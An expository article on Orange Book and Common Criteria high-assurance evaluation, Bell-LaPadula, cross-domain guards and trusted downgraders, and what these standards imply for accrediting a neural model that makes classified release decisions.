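# High-assurance security evaluation and neural models that make release decisions

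## What is a release decision, and what does it mean to accredit the software that makes it?

A release decision determines whether an item of information may pass to people or networks cleared for less than its source. For example, when an analyst on a Secret network writes a summary for a partner with a lower clearance, a person or program must decide whether it can be sent. A mistake can expose classified information to people not cleared to see it, and nobody can undo the disclosure. Governments therefore hold programs that make these decisions to strict standards. The two most important sets of published criteria are the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), better known as the Orange Book, and the international Common Criteria (2022), which a group of governments maintains. At their highest levels, both require security-critical code to be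 simple, fully specified and exhaustively analysed. A neural model, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights learned from data, has almost none of these properties, so anyone who wants one to make release decisions must find other grounds for relying on it.

### Classification levels and the rule against writing down

US regulations, as the Department of Defense summarised them in 1985, sort classified information into Top Secret, Secret and Confidential. Computer systems add the unofficial label Unclassified for everything else. A full security level also includes a set of categories, which mark a subject or a permitted audience. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2019) gives the example "Australian Eyes Only". One level *dominates* another when its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Some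 levels cannot be ranked against each other. For example, neither Secret with category X nor Secret with category Y dominates the other, so clearance for one gives no right to information at the other.

The standard formal treatment of these rules is the Bell–LaPadula model of the 1970s, which takes its name from its two authors. Its subjects are people and the programs that run on their behalf, and its objects are files, messages and devices. Bellovin (2005), in a set of lecture notes, gives the two main rules in compact form. With L for the level of a subject s or an object o, they are:

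- s may read o only if L(s) dominates L(o);
- s may write to o only if L(o) dominates L(s).

The reading rule, or simple security condition, only restates what a clearance means. The writing rule, or star property, is commonly called "no write down". Nibaldi (1979), in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, observes that the reading rule might be enough if software did not copy information, by accident or on purpose, into objects at lower levels. The classic example is the Trojan horse, a program that does something useful and also something hidden. When a cleared user runs a doctored text editor, it runs with that user's right to read Secret files, so the reading rule does not stop it from copying one into an Unclassified folder. The star property blocks the copy, whether or not it was deliberate. A companion rule, tranquility, fixes the classification of each object so that a program cannot get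 round the star property by relabelling the file.

These rules depend only on labels, not on content. If a program running at Secret writes a note that the canteen opens at eight, the note is Secret and nobody on a lower network may have it. But organisations have to send some information to lower networks. The ordinary uses listed by the Australian Signals Directorate include fixed-format messages between government and military systems, and business files that leave isolated networks. Nibaldi's example is an unclassified passage taken from a classified document. Lowering the passage's label breaks tranquility, and copying it into a lower file breaks the star property, so the model forbids releasing it even though the release would be harmless and lawful.

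Every working system therefore makes exceptions, and the Department of Defense allowed for them in its policy, under which data must not move into storage of a lower classification unless someone has authorised its downgrading. A downgrader is a program or person permitted to move information to a lower classification. A program that does this is a *trusted subject*, which means that it is exempt from the star property and that everyone else relies on it not to misuse the exemption. A program is called "trusted" because the system depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust.

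The formal model gives little help in deciding how a trusted subject ought to behave. As McLean (1985) presents it in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, the star property applies to a chosen set of subjects, and the trusted subjects are those outside the set. McLean also showed how little a proof about such a model can establish by itself. He replaced the star property with its reverse, which lets secret information flow into unclassified files (his example was the Washington Post), and then proved the same "Basic Security Theorem" that others had cited in the original model's favour. The theorem establishes only that a system that starts in a state meeting the definition of security, and makes only moves that respect the definition, will continue to meet it. It does not establish whether the definition is a good one.

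For a downgrader, that open question is most of the problem. Nibaldi notes that a system with trusted subjects needs an additional model of the ways they are allowed to break the general rules, and that this model and its proof grow more complex as the subjects' duties widen. The rules for a program that removes one field from a fixed-format report might fit on a page, but it is hard to imagine comparably short rules for judging whether a paragraph of prose reveals a source.

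### Guards, and what the rest of the system depends on

A guard is a system between two networks of different classification that checks each item and passes or blocks it. The Australian Signals Directorate treats guards as one component of a "cross domain solution", its name for the whole assured connection. It calls the more sensitive network the high side and the other the low side. A guard that controls transfers from high to low accepts a message only from an authenticated source. It filters the content, often rewrites it into a cleaner form, and checks it against predefined rules. It also checks that the message has been approved for release, though the approval may come from the source network. The guard blocks everything by default, and the channel should stay closed if a component fails.

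People can hide data inside valid data in effectively unlimited ways, so the Directorate thinks a guard that handles complex formats can limit a hidden channel but is unlikely to eliminate it. A filter that looks for forbidden words (called "dirty words") will not by itself stop a deliberate leak. Confidence in the checks also falls as the data becomes more complex, which is a reason to restrict the types of data a guard accepts.

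Most thinking about such mechanisms starts from the *reference monitor*, an idea from a 1972 study that James P. Anderson's company carried out for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every access by a subject to an object. As the Department of Defense restates the study's conclusions, an implementation must be tamperproof, must be used for every access, and must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". An engineer can meet the first two requirements by building strong protections around the mechanism. The third limits the size of the mechanism itself, which is an immediate difficulty for a program with millions or billions of learned weights.

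The *trusted computing base*, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware and software on which enforcement of the security policy depends. The Department of Defense chose this broader term partly to cover systems whose checking mechanism is too large or complex to meet the third requirement in full. But it places systems that rely mainly on test results in the lower evaluation classes, because computer systems are too complex to test exhaustively and a later attack may always succeed.

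The TCB must include every component that could break the policy by misbehaving. According to the Department, one form a TCB can take is a "front-end security filter", a process that applies the policy to data before the data leaves. This is close to what a guard does. If a neural model's output determines whether a message is released, the model is part of the TCB, however small the rest of the guard is.

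*Assurance* is the grounds for confidence that a security function works as claimed. Two guards may offer the same filters with the same settings, but one provides more assurance if it alone comes with a specification, a design analysis and records of hostile testing. The Department of Defense divides assurance into two kinds. Operational assurance comes from features and architecture that keep the security policy in force while the system runs. Life-cycle assurance comes from controlled design, development and maintenance, with a new evaluation after any change that could affect protection, which for a neural model would include retraining.

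### Evaluating a product and accrediting a system

Evaluation is the technical examination of a product against published criteria. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the remaining risk and let a system operate in a given setting. The Department of Defense warned that a completed product evaluation is not accreditation for any particular use. Its intermediate step was certification, which supports the official's decision with a technical evaluation of the particular system. The Common Criteria also exclude accreditation from their scope and treat evaluation results as one input to it.

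The Common Criteria call whatever is being evaluated the *target of evaluation*, or TOE, which may be a whole product, part of one, or several together. A document called the security target lists the threats and states which protective measures the TOE provides and which its surroundings must provide. Evaluators check the TOE's measures and assume that the surroundings are as described. The assurance requirements determine how rigorously they check, and come in seven graded packages, the *evaluation assurance levels* EAL1 to EAL7. *Attack potential* measures the effort an attack needs and is scored from time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. The Common Criteria also warn that evaluators can get meaningless results if they use unsuitable methods or apply the criteria to inappropriate products, and this warning bears on neural models.

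Suppose a guard has passed an evaluation for filtering fixed-format logistics reports, on the assumptions that only authenticated officers submit them and that an administrator keeps the rules current. An agency then installs it between a Secret network and the internet and sends free text through it. The evaluation report is still accurate, but it helps the agency very little. The accrediting official has to ask who is on the low side, how much damage a leak would do, what other controls back up the guard and whether exchanging information is worth the risk.

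The answers change from one installation to the next. The Department of Defense asked for more assurance as the perceived risk rose, for instance when the data and users on a system had a wider range of sensitivities and clearances. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that accepting the risk of one cross domain solution does not automatically mean accepting the risk of another, and that a new use can weaken a previously sound installation. It also considers an entire cross domain solution unlikely to go through its High Assurance evaluation programme, though it encourages the use of high-assurance components such as data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. So even with conventional software, the official usually decides on a system when evaluators have examined only parts of it.

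The official has to defend two claims about the controls, which the Common Criteria terms sufficiency and correctness. The controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as claimed, and correct if they do work as claimed. A guard can fail on either count. A filter that implements its rules perfectly is still insufficient if the rules overlook something an adversary would find useful.

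Some of this vocabulary is out of date. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, the Orange Book's ratings are no longer in use, and the Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, has replaced the process of certification and accreditation. Officials now often call the final decision "authorization", but a named person still makes it for a particular system in a particular place.

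### A neural model in the guard

The neural model in a guard could be a classifier or a language model. A classifier gives the message a score, and the guard releases or blocks the message according to a threshold that the owner has set. A language model, which produces text, receives the message with written release rules and outputs a judgement, perhaps with reasons. Either way, the model's behaviour comes from training on examples, and no programmer writes the rule that it ends up applying. Some installations also show *nondeterminism*, meaning that the same input can give different outputs on different runs.

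An example with invented figures shows how much can be demanded of a guard. A guard receives 10,000 free-text messages a day from a Secret network, bound for a network whose users hold lower clearances. Of these, 500 contain something that is not releasable. The owner will tolerate one *wrong release* a year, meaning the release of an item that the guard should have blocked.

Over a year the guard receives 500 × 365 = 182,500 messages that it should stop, and it may release only one of them. The *miss rate*, the share of non-releasable messages that the guard releases, must therefore be no higher than 1 in 182,500, or about 5.5 in a million. A model that caught 99.9 per cent of non-releasable messages would release some 180 a year, or about one every other day. A model that caught 99.999 per cent would still exceed the limit, with nearly two a year. Rates this low are also hard to demonstrate,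 because a test has to contain a very large number of non-releasable messages before a result with no misses is strong evidence.

The owner's limit does not cover releasable messages that are wrongly blocked, so a guard that blocked everything would meet it. If the guard blocked 1 per cent of the 9,500 releasable messages, 95 a day would wait for a human reviewer or never arrive. A stricter threshold that reduces wrong releases will usually increase that number.

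One wrong release a year is also an average over ordinary traffic. If wrong releases occurred independently at that rate, about one year in four would have two or more. The average is even less informative when a sender wants to get a particular message out, because he can reword it until some version passes. The Australian Signals Directorate lists both malicious insiders and authorised users who spill data by accident among the threats to a cross domain solution, and a guard has to protect against both.

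## What do the Orange Book and the Common Criteria require at their highest levels?

At their highest levels, the Orange Book and the Common Criteria both require people to analyse the whole security mechanism as well as test it. The reasoning comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the US Air Force study that introduced the reference monitor. The study started from the problem of a *malicious user*, someone with legitimate access to a shared computer who writes programs to take control of it.

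The Air Force had mostly avoided this problem by clearing every user of a machine for its most sensitive data and then guarding the perimeter. It now wanted people with different clearances to share machines, partly because separate computers and extra clearances were expensive. Anderson estimated that secure sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 per cent. But the designers of commercial operating systems had planned for accidents, not attacks. Anderson thought patches would not help, because when engineers add protections piecemeal, nobody can tell whether they have missed a place that needs one.

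One existing way to check a system was to have a "tiger team" try to break into it, and every known team had succeeded. Anderson still doubted the method's value, because the result depends on the team's skill and because fixing the flaws a team finds gives no assurance that it found them all. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but if the team fails, the system's security is still unknown, so certification needed some other basis.

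### The three requirements of 1972

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, and the study gave a reason for each of its three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamperproof, because its checks are worthless if a user can alter it.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs have to bypass it, they become part of the security mechanism, and they too must be tamperproof and small enough to analyse.
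- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because people have to establish that it works correctly in all cases. Without that, Anderson concluded, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

The point about bypassing applies to downgraders. By Anderson's reasoning, a trusted subject needs the same complete analysis as the mechanism whose rule it bypasses, and should not be treated as just an ordinary application with a special permission.

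Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, running on the HIS 635 computer, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged too large to analyze and test completely. The system also failed the requirement to resist tampering, since several teams had already penetrated it.

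Anderson did see a way to run a more limited system on the hardware of the day. If users could only query a database, not write programs, designers could build the checks into the query software. The main remaining risk was a *trap door*, a hidden way round the controls that someone might plant during development or maintenance. Everyone who built or maintained the system would therefore need a clearance.

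A general-purpose secure system needed a longer chain of evidence. Its developers would first write a model of the security policy and prove the model secure. They would then show that the design still matched the model at each stage, and finally that the finished system matched the design. The highest class in the Orange Book requires much the same steps.

### From "small" to "sufficiently simple"

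Early implementations of the reference monitor were called *security kernels*, meaning the hardware and software that do the checking. The Department of Defense also wanted to rate commercial systems that had no kernel, so it reinterpreted the requirement that the mechanism be small. The trusted computing base (TCB) instead had to be of "sufficiently simple organization and complexity" for complete analysis and testing.

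This relaxes the size requirement but still requires completeness. A long program might qualify if its separate parts and regular structure let analysts work through it piece by piece. The Department also asked for a TCB as simple as its functions permit. This allows more complexity for harder functions, but developers must still do the analysis that the higher classes require. The Department warned that confidence falls as the amount of code grows.

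The Department said that the Orange Book's assurance requirements apply without special interpretation to everything from dedicated controllers to large shared systems, so they are relevant to guards as well as operating systems. Many of the required security features do assume an operating system, and the Department accepted that these might need interpretation for other products. It also recognised that an embedded system may enforce a policy about things that only the application can identify, in which case the TCB includes the application software that enforces the policy. A guard's content filter is an example, because an operating system can read a file's Secret label but cannot detect that a paragraph names a source.

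### What class A1 requires

The Orange Book sorts systems into four divisions, from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection), with numbered classes inside the upper three. A1 is the highest class it fully defines. A1 requires the same security features as B3, the class below, but also requires stronger evidence that they work and stricter control over development and delivery.

The trusted computing base (TCB) must use a complete and conceptually simple protection mechanism with precisely defined behaviour. Its designers must divide it into largely independent modules, give each module only the privileges it needs, and make significant use of layering. They must put significant effort into minimising the TCB's complexity and leave out any module that protection does not depend on.

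The developer then writes a series of descriptions, each more concrete than the last, and shows that each agrees with the one before:

- A formal model states the security policy in mathematical terms. The developer must prove that the model is consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy.
- A *formal top-level specification* describes what the TCB does at its interface, including its effects, exceptions and error messages. The developer shows that it agrees with the model, by formal methods where tools exist and informally elsewhere. A second specification describes the same behaviour in ordinary language.
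- The implementation comes last. The developer maps the parts of the formal specification to the source code and argues informally that they correspond.

A very simple guard can illustrate these steps. Suppose it passes only fixed-format reports, and every field in a report must come from a fixed list of permitted values. Let Low be the set of reports that have reached the lower network. The model could define security as the following condition:

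- for every report m in Low, and every field f of m, f is in Permitted.

The formal specification would describe one operation, Release(m). If every field of m is in Permitted, the operation adds m to Low. Otherwise it leaves Low unchanged and returns an error. The proof is by induction. The condition holds at the start because Low is empty. If it holds before Release(m), it also holds afterwards, because the operation adds only a report that satisfies it. No other operation writes to Low, so the condition always holds. The developer would then match each part of the specification to source code, such as the routine that compares a field with the list and the routine that writes to the lower network.

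The proof is short because membership of a list is a precise condition. It does not show that the list contains the right values. McLean found the same limit in the Basic Security Theorem.

#### Covert channels

A *covert channel* is any channel that a program can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. In a storage channel, one program writes to a location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of a shared resource so that another can detect the change in response time. The developer of an A1 system must use formal methods to search thoroughly for covert channels, measure or estimate the maximum rate of each one it finds, and justify any that remain.

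The Department offered guidance on acceptable rates, because closing a channel often slows the system for everyone:

- It called more than 100 bits per second "high", since many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.
- It considered less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings.
- It asked that the TCB be able to audit the use of channels that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, wherever possible.

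Even at the acceptable rate of one bit per second, a channel can leak 86,400 bits a day, or about 10,800 characters of plain text. The example guard receives 9,500 releasable messages a day. If each carried one hidden bit, for instance in a choice between two synonyms, the rate would be about 0.11 bits per second, just above the level at which the Department wanted auditing. With ten hidden bits in each message, the rate would exceed 1 bit per second.

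#### Penetration testing and the pass rule

A1 also requires an attack by a skilled team. Its members must thoroughly understand the implementation, and they analyse and test the design documents, source code and object code. The Department's guidelines for division A specify at least three people, two of them with master's degrees in computer science or the equivalent. At least two must have completed a security test on another system, and at least one must have roughly the programming skill needed to add a device driver to the system under test. The team must devise at least 25 attacks specific to the system. Testing lasts three to six months, with at least 50 hours of hands-on work per member. For division C, the guidelines require five such attacks and at least one month of testing.

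A system passes only if the team finds no design flaws and no more than a few correctable implementation flaws, and there is "reasonable confidence that few remain". The developer must correct every flaw found, and the team must then retest to check that the corrections worked and introduced no new flaws.

This rule makes sense given what the developer has already shown. A single design flaw would mean that the formal analysis had missed something or had started from a bad model. Evaluators can expect some implementation flaws because the link between specification and code is informal, and the team can use that link to decide where to attack. Anderson's objection to tiger teams is therefore weaker here, since a failed attack adds to an existing argument about the design and is not the only support for the security claim.

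#### Control of changes and delivery

The remaining requirements ensure that the system in use is the one that the evaluators examined. Throughout the system's life, the developer must control changes to the formal model, specifications, source code, running object code and tests, and keep them all consistent. The developer must also have a tool that compares each new version of the TCB with the previous one, to confirm that only the intended changes are present. *Trusted distribution* requires the customer's copy to match the master copy exactly.

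### Where A1 stops

The Orange Book calls class A1 "Verified Design", which is accurate because formal methods connect the policy to the top-level specification but not to the source code. A routine could still contain an error even though the specification it implements is provably secure. The developer's mapping from specification to code and the team's tests guard against such errors.

The Department left proofs of source code to a category called "Beyond Class (A1)", and it regarded most of that category as beyond the technology of 1985. Formally verifying an operating system's security-relevant code had proved difficult. Such a proof needs a programming language with a complete formal semantics and a sequence of increasingly detailed specifications. Experience had shown that proofs about code succeeded only when the most detailed specification closely matched the code.

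The same category contained two precautions that Anderson had wanted in 1972. One was to have cleared people design the TCB in a trusted facility. The other was to consider whether the compiler and similar tools were correct, since a compiler could insert a trap door that doesn't appear in the source code. So A1 was already a compromise between what seemed desirable and what developers seemed able to achieve.

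### Why reliance on test results leads to a lower class

The Department's reason for placing systems that rely mainly on test results in the lower classes applies to any mechanism too complex to analyse. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. In some systems, engineers have added the security mechanisms instead of building them in as a basic aim of the design. The TCB then covers much of the whole system.
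2. Such a TCB lacks the conceptual simplicity of a security kernel, so it does not lend itself to extensive analysis.
3. The best way to judge how far to trust the system is therefore by test results.
4. No test procedure can be truly exhaustive for something as complex as a computer system, so a later attempt at penetration could always succeed.
5. Such systems must therefore go into the lower evaluation classes.

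Nobody can test a security kernel exhaustively either, so the fourth step cannot by itself separate the two kinds of system. But analysing a simple design lets evaluators generalise from the tests they run. Suppose a guard checks a 20-letter field against a list of 500 permitted codes. The field has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take hundreds of trillions of years. An analyst who reads the code, however, can see that it compares the value with each entry on the list and blocks anything that does not match. Tests of the 500 codes and a modest number of other values then support a conclusion about every possible value. Without a structure the analyst can follow, each test result is evidence mainly about the input tested and perhaps about others like it.

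The first step refers to systems with security added later, but the later steps depend on whether people can analyse the system, not on when engineers added security. A mechanism designed for security from the start can still be too complex to analyse, and its evaluators would again have to rely on test results. The argument is therefore a problem even for a neural model trained solely to make release decisions.

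The Department ranked systems by how much confidence the evidence justifies, and reserved higher-risk settings for those that people had analysed. It did not claim that a system supported mainly by tests is useless or that nobody may accredit it. By this standard, a guard between a Secret network and the internet operates in a high-risk setting, because the data is sensitive and people on the internet may have no clearance.

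Testing a large random sample of inputs can put an upper limit on how often a system fails in ordinary use. But that limit does not apply to malicious users, who do not choose their inputs at random.

### The Common Criteria from EAL5 to EAL7

The Common Criteria build each evaluation assurance level (EAL) from a set of components. A component's name gives its class, family and rank. For example, ADV_FSP.6 is the sixth and most demanding component in the functional specification family (FSP) of the development class (ADV). A higher EAL replaces some components with higher-ranked ones and adds others.

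Many of the differences near the top concern how precisely the developer must describe the product. A semi-formal description uses a restricted notation with defined meanings, whereas a formal one also has a mathematical basis that supports proof. The most important families for comparison with A1 are:

- **ADV_FSP**, the functional specification, describes what the security functions do at their interfaces. EAL5 and EAL6 both require a complete semi-formal version with additional error information. EAL7 adds a formal specification.
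- **ADV_TDS**, the design, describes how the product is divided into parts. It is semi-formal and modular at EAL5 and becomes more complete at EAL6. EAL7 adds a formal presentation of the high-level design.
- **ADV_INT**, the internal structure, requires "well-structured internals" at EAL5. From EAL6 onwards ADV_INT.3 requires "minimally complex internals", which is the closest counterpart to the Orange Book's demand for simplicity.
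- **ADV_SPM**, the policy model, does not appear at EAL5. EAL6 and EAL7 both include ADV_SPM.1, a formal model of selected security policies.
- **ADV_IMP**, the implementation, means the source code in the case of most software. EAL5 requires the developer to provide it. EAL6 and EAL7 require ADV_IMP.2, a complete mapping of it.
- **ATE_COV**, test coverage, concerns how fully the developer's tests cover the functional specification. EAL6 and EAL7 require ATE_COV.3, a rigorous analysis of this.
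- **AVA_VAN**, vulnerability analysis, sets the strength of attack that the product must resist. EAL5 requires resistance to attackers with moderate attack potential. AVA_VAN.5, at EAL6 and EAL7, raises this to high attack potential.

EAL7 also requires more thorough testing than EAL5 and EAL6. Tests must extend down to the implementation, and evaluators must independently confirm all the developer's test results instead of only a selection. The following table compares these requirements with those of A1.

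| Subject | Class A1 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model | Formal, with proof | None | ADV_SPM.1: formal, selected policies | ADV_SPM.1 |
| Functional specification | Formal, plus one in ordinary language | ADV_FSP.5: semi-formal | ADV_FSP.5 | ADV_FSP.6: adds a formal specification |
| Design | Modular and layered | ADV_TDS.4: semi-formal, modular | ADV_TDS.5: complete semi-formal | ADV_TDS.6: adds a formal high-level design |
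| Simplicity | Complexity minimised; modules not critical to protection left out | ADV_INT.2: well structured | ADV_INT.3: minimally complex | ADV_INT.3 |
| Implementation | Informal mapping of specification to source code | ADV_IMP.1: provided to evaluators | ADV_IMP.2: complete mapping | ADV_IMP.2 |
| Test coverage | Tests show agreement with the formal specification | ATE_COV.2: analysis of coverage | ATE_COV.3: rigorous analysis | ATE_COV.3 |
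| Attack | No design flaws; few implementation flaws | AVA_VAN.4: resists moderate attack potential | AVA_VAN.5: resists high attack potential | AVA_VAN.5 |
| Covert channels | Formal search, with rates | No separate component | No separate component | No separate component |

The A1 and EAL7 ratings mean different things, even though their columns look similar. An A1 rating covers a fixed set of security features as well as the evidence for them, while an EAL covers only the evidence. The product's security target specifies which functions that evidence is about, so an official who sees "EAL7" on a certificate has to read the security target to learn what the product does.

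The policy model in ADV_SPM.1 covers selected policies, so a guard's developer might formally model the rule that every message must pass through the filter but not the rule the filter uses to judge content. The model could be useful, but it would not address whether the filter's judgements are right.

Neither the Orange Book's top rating, A1, nor the Common Criteria's, EAL7, requires formal verification of the source code. EAL7 extends formal description to the high-level design and requires tests at the implementation level.

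#### Limits on claiming a high level

Under the Common Criteria, EAL6 is meant for high-risk situations where the value of the protected assets justifies the extra cost, and EAL7 for extremely high-risk ones. A guard on a classified network would often fit these descriptions. But according to the 2022 text, practical use of EAL7 is limited to products with "tightly focused security functionality that is amenable to extensive formal analysis". EAL7 therefore suits a device with one narrow, precisely defined job, and a need for strong protection is not enough to make a product suitable. A small number of products have met EAL7.

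A developer also cannot claim an EAL with one of its components missing. The Common Criteria do allow a developer to *augment* an EAL by adding a component or substituting a higher-ranked one, provided the developer justifies the addition. If a guard met everything in EAL6 except the simplicity requirement, ADV_INT.3, its developer would have to claim a lower level and could then add stronger components, such as the vulnerability analysis from EAL6.

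The Orange Book and the Common Criteria both imply that a developer who wants a high rating has to plan the product's structure from the start. The Common Criteria describe EAL4 as the highest level at which retrofitting an existing product line is likely to be economically feasible, and a product at EAL5 is expected to have been designed with that level in mind. The reason in the Common Criteria is cost, whereas the Orange Book's was the limited value of test results.

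### The 2026 edition and exact conformance

ISO and IEC publish the Common Criteria as ISO/IEC 15408. They issued new editions of the relevant parts in 2026, but the changes do not affect this comparison. In ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the foreword to Part 3, which defines the assurance components, lists only two main changes: a review of terminology, and the addition of a developer action that the previous edition had omitted from ADV_SPM.1, the policy model component. For Part 5, which defines the EALs, ISO/IEC list revised terminology and corrected mistakes. All seven levels remain, and neither list mentions machine learning.

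A more important change is that the US evaluation scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, has replaced EALs with *exact conformance* to protection profiles. A protection profile sets out the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. Under exact conformance, an evaluation may not go beyond the scope of the profile that the product claims to meet. The 2022 revision of the Common Criteria adopted this approach, and it does not let a developer augment an EAL in a security target that claims exact conformance. It also formalised *evaluation activities*, which give evaluators objective guidelines for checking individual security functions.

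Evaluating products against a profile makes the results easier for buyers to compare, because evaluators check the same functions in the same way. Two products at EAL5, by contrast, might have security targets with little in common. But a developer gets no credit for doing more than the profile requires. Someone who has built a minimally complex guard and formally modelled its policy cannot use a US evaluation to demonstrate this unless the profile requires it.

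A US evaluation of the example guard would therefore depend on a profile that covered guards for free text. That profile would need objective checks for whether software judges the content of prose correctly. The EAL6 and EAL7 requirements would offer limited help because they concern how to examine a simple and fully described design.

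## What has high-assurance evaluation established about kernels, guards and downgraders?

High-assurance evaluation has produced good evidence that a few small mechanisms keep data at different levels apart or let it flow in only one direction, but no comparable evidence that a program can judge whether prose is releasable. In the early guards, people either made that judgement themselves or set rules for it beforehand, and the formal work concerned whether the software followed those decisions or rules.

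### The A1 kernels

Few products reached A1, the Orange Book's top class. Lipner's yearly counts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* add up to 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998. Four were at A1, and 60 were at C2 or B1, which have much weaker assurance requirements.

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), a minicomputer with its own security kernel, received the first A1 rating in 1985. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, put the kernel at about 10,000 lines of Pascal. Security also depended on another 10,000 lines of trusted C that ran outside the kernel. The verification tools were slow and could not completely process a complex specification, so engineers had to do a lot of tedious analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original machines and never broke even. When it moved the system to newer hardware, its marketing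 staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3, and the company did no more formal work.

Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, took longer. The System Development Corporation started it in 1984 and received an A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. On an earlier network project, the company had used separate teams for the specification and the code. The programmers finished first, and the other team ended up deriving the specification from the code, so the specification could no longer guide the programming. For Blacker, the company taught each team the other's methods and had the formal specialists review the code. Even so, they wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before they were satisfied.

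GEMSOS, a kernel from Gemini Computers, reached A1 in 1994 as the core of a network processor. Digital Equipment conceived a kernel for its VAX computers in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full field tests in late 1989, but the kernel never reached A1. When the field tests began, it had almost 50,000 executable statements. The team never completed its formal top-level specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines.

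The developers believed that the VAX kernel could earn an A1 rating, and the field test went well, but Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that there were too few buyers. Export controls would have blocked many sales, the hardware was ageing, and customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. The cancellation therefore provides evidence about the market for A1 systems but little about whether the kernel was secure.

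### From proofs of designs to proofs of code

A1 required a proof about the design but only an informal argument about the code, and specialists disagreed about the value of this. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof" in 1985. They pointed out that a verified design deserves no trust until someone shows that the running program implements it. Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute that worked on secure operating systems, replied that proofs of code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong. He also thought that vendors changed their products too quickly for anyone to prove a whole system, so finding flaws in the design was the most useful work.

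Both arguments seem right, but Neumann's point matters more for a release decision, because a guard with a wrong release rule will make mistakes even if its code follows the rule exactly.

Proofs of code also took a great deal of labor. One of the few early proofs to be completed covered the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate, based on that project, that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines a day. At that rate, with 220 working days a year, verifying the SCOMP kernel would have taken between 8 and 23 person-years, and the VAX kernel between 38 and 114.

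The best-known later success is seL4, a small general-purpose kernel. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof that its C code matches its formal specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000, or roughly 23 for each line of code. The team reported about 20 person-years of work on the proof, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable tools and methods. That is two to four lines of code per person per day, close to the estimate from the 1980s. The comparison is rough because the languages and proofs differ, but it suggests that better tools made it possible to finish such a proof, though the work remained slow.

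The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program and proved that the kernel controls information flow between programs, except through timing channels. If the designers of a guard built on seL4 configure the kernel correctly, there could therefore be very strong evidence that messages reach the lower network only through the guard's filter. But the kernel handles a message as a string of bytes, and none of the theorems about the kernel cover what the message means.

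### What the EAL7 products do

The products that have reached EAL7, the highest Common Criteria level, do very little. The standard examples are data diodes, including Fox-IT's Fox DataDiode and Tenix's Interactive Link Data Diode. In a typical diode, an optical fibre joins a sending circuit that has no light detector to a receiving circuit that has no light source. The main claim evaluators check is that no information can travel back to the sender.

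Organisations usually install a diode so that a high network can receive data from a low one without leaking anything back. A diode installed the other way round will pass all high-side data that reaches it to the low network. People can analyse a diode so thoroughly largely because it never has to treat one message differently from another.

ProvenCore, a small kernel from the French company Prove & Run, has also reached EAL7. It does more than a diode, but its main job is to isolate programs from each other. For both diodes and kernels, the security claim is about which component can send data to which. No guard that judges free text appears to have reached EAL7.

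### The trusted-subject problem

ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s, is an early example of what happens when classifications can only rise. It gave each new file the highest classification of any file the user had opened in that session, and limited access to people who had permission for all of those files. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that Pentagon users kept creating files that they could not reopen after closing them.

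Trusted subjects are the necessary exceptions to the star property, but not all of them lower classifications. A print spooler, the program that queues documents for printers, may have to read Top Secret documents and also write to a Secret queue, which breaks the star property. But its duty is simply never to put a document into a queue of a lower level. Its developer can state this duty precisely, and a proof can cover all of it because the duty depends only on labels.

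A downgrader lowers the classification of information, which the spooler must never do, so its specification needs a condition for when this is allowed. Nibaldi's example of a trusted process avoids the difficulty of defining that condition by letting a user change the classification. The program can check who the user is and which item he selected, but the user decides whether the item is really unclassified.

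The ACCAT Guard of the late 1970s worked in the same way. The contractor Logicon built it for the US Navy and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to connect databases at different security levels. An officer had to review material before it could go from the high side to the low side. The downgrading program therefore had to release only items the officer had approved and send exactly the text he had seen, a condition that a proof could address.

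The formal work on such guards was incomplete when Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, surveyed them. His tables include these five projects:

| Guard | Task | Operator | Formal verification in 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCAT Guard | Filter and sanitise data passing between databases | Yes | Planned for some parts |
| LSI Guard | Version of the ACCAT Guard for a single operator | Yes | None |
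| FORSCOM Guard | Filter traffic between terminals and a host computer | Yes | Planned |
| RAP Guard | Filter similar traffic for Space Shuttle planning | No | Unknown; guard still at the planning stage |
| Message Flow Modulator | Filter and transform outgoing messages | None listed | Full verification under way |

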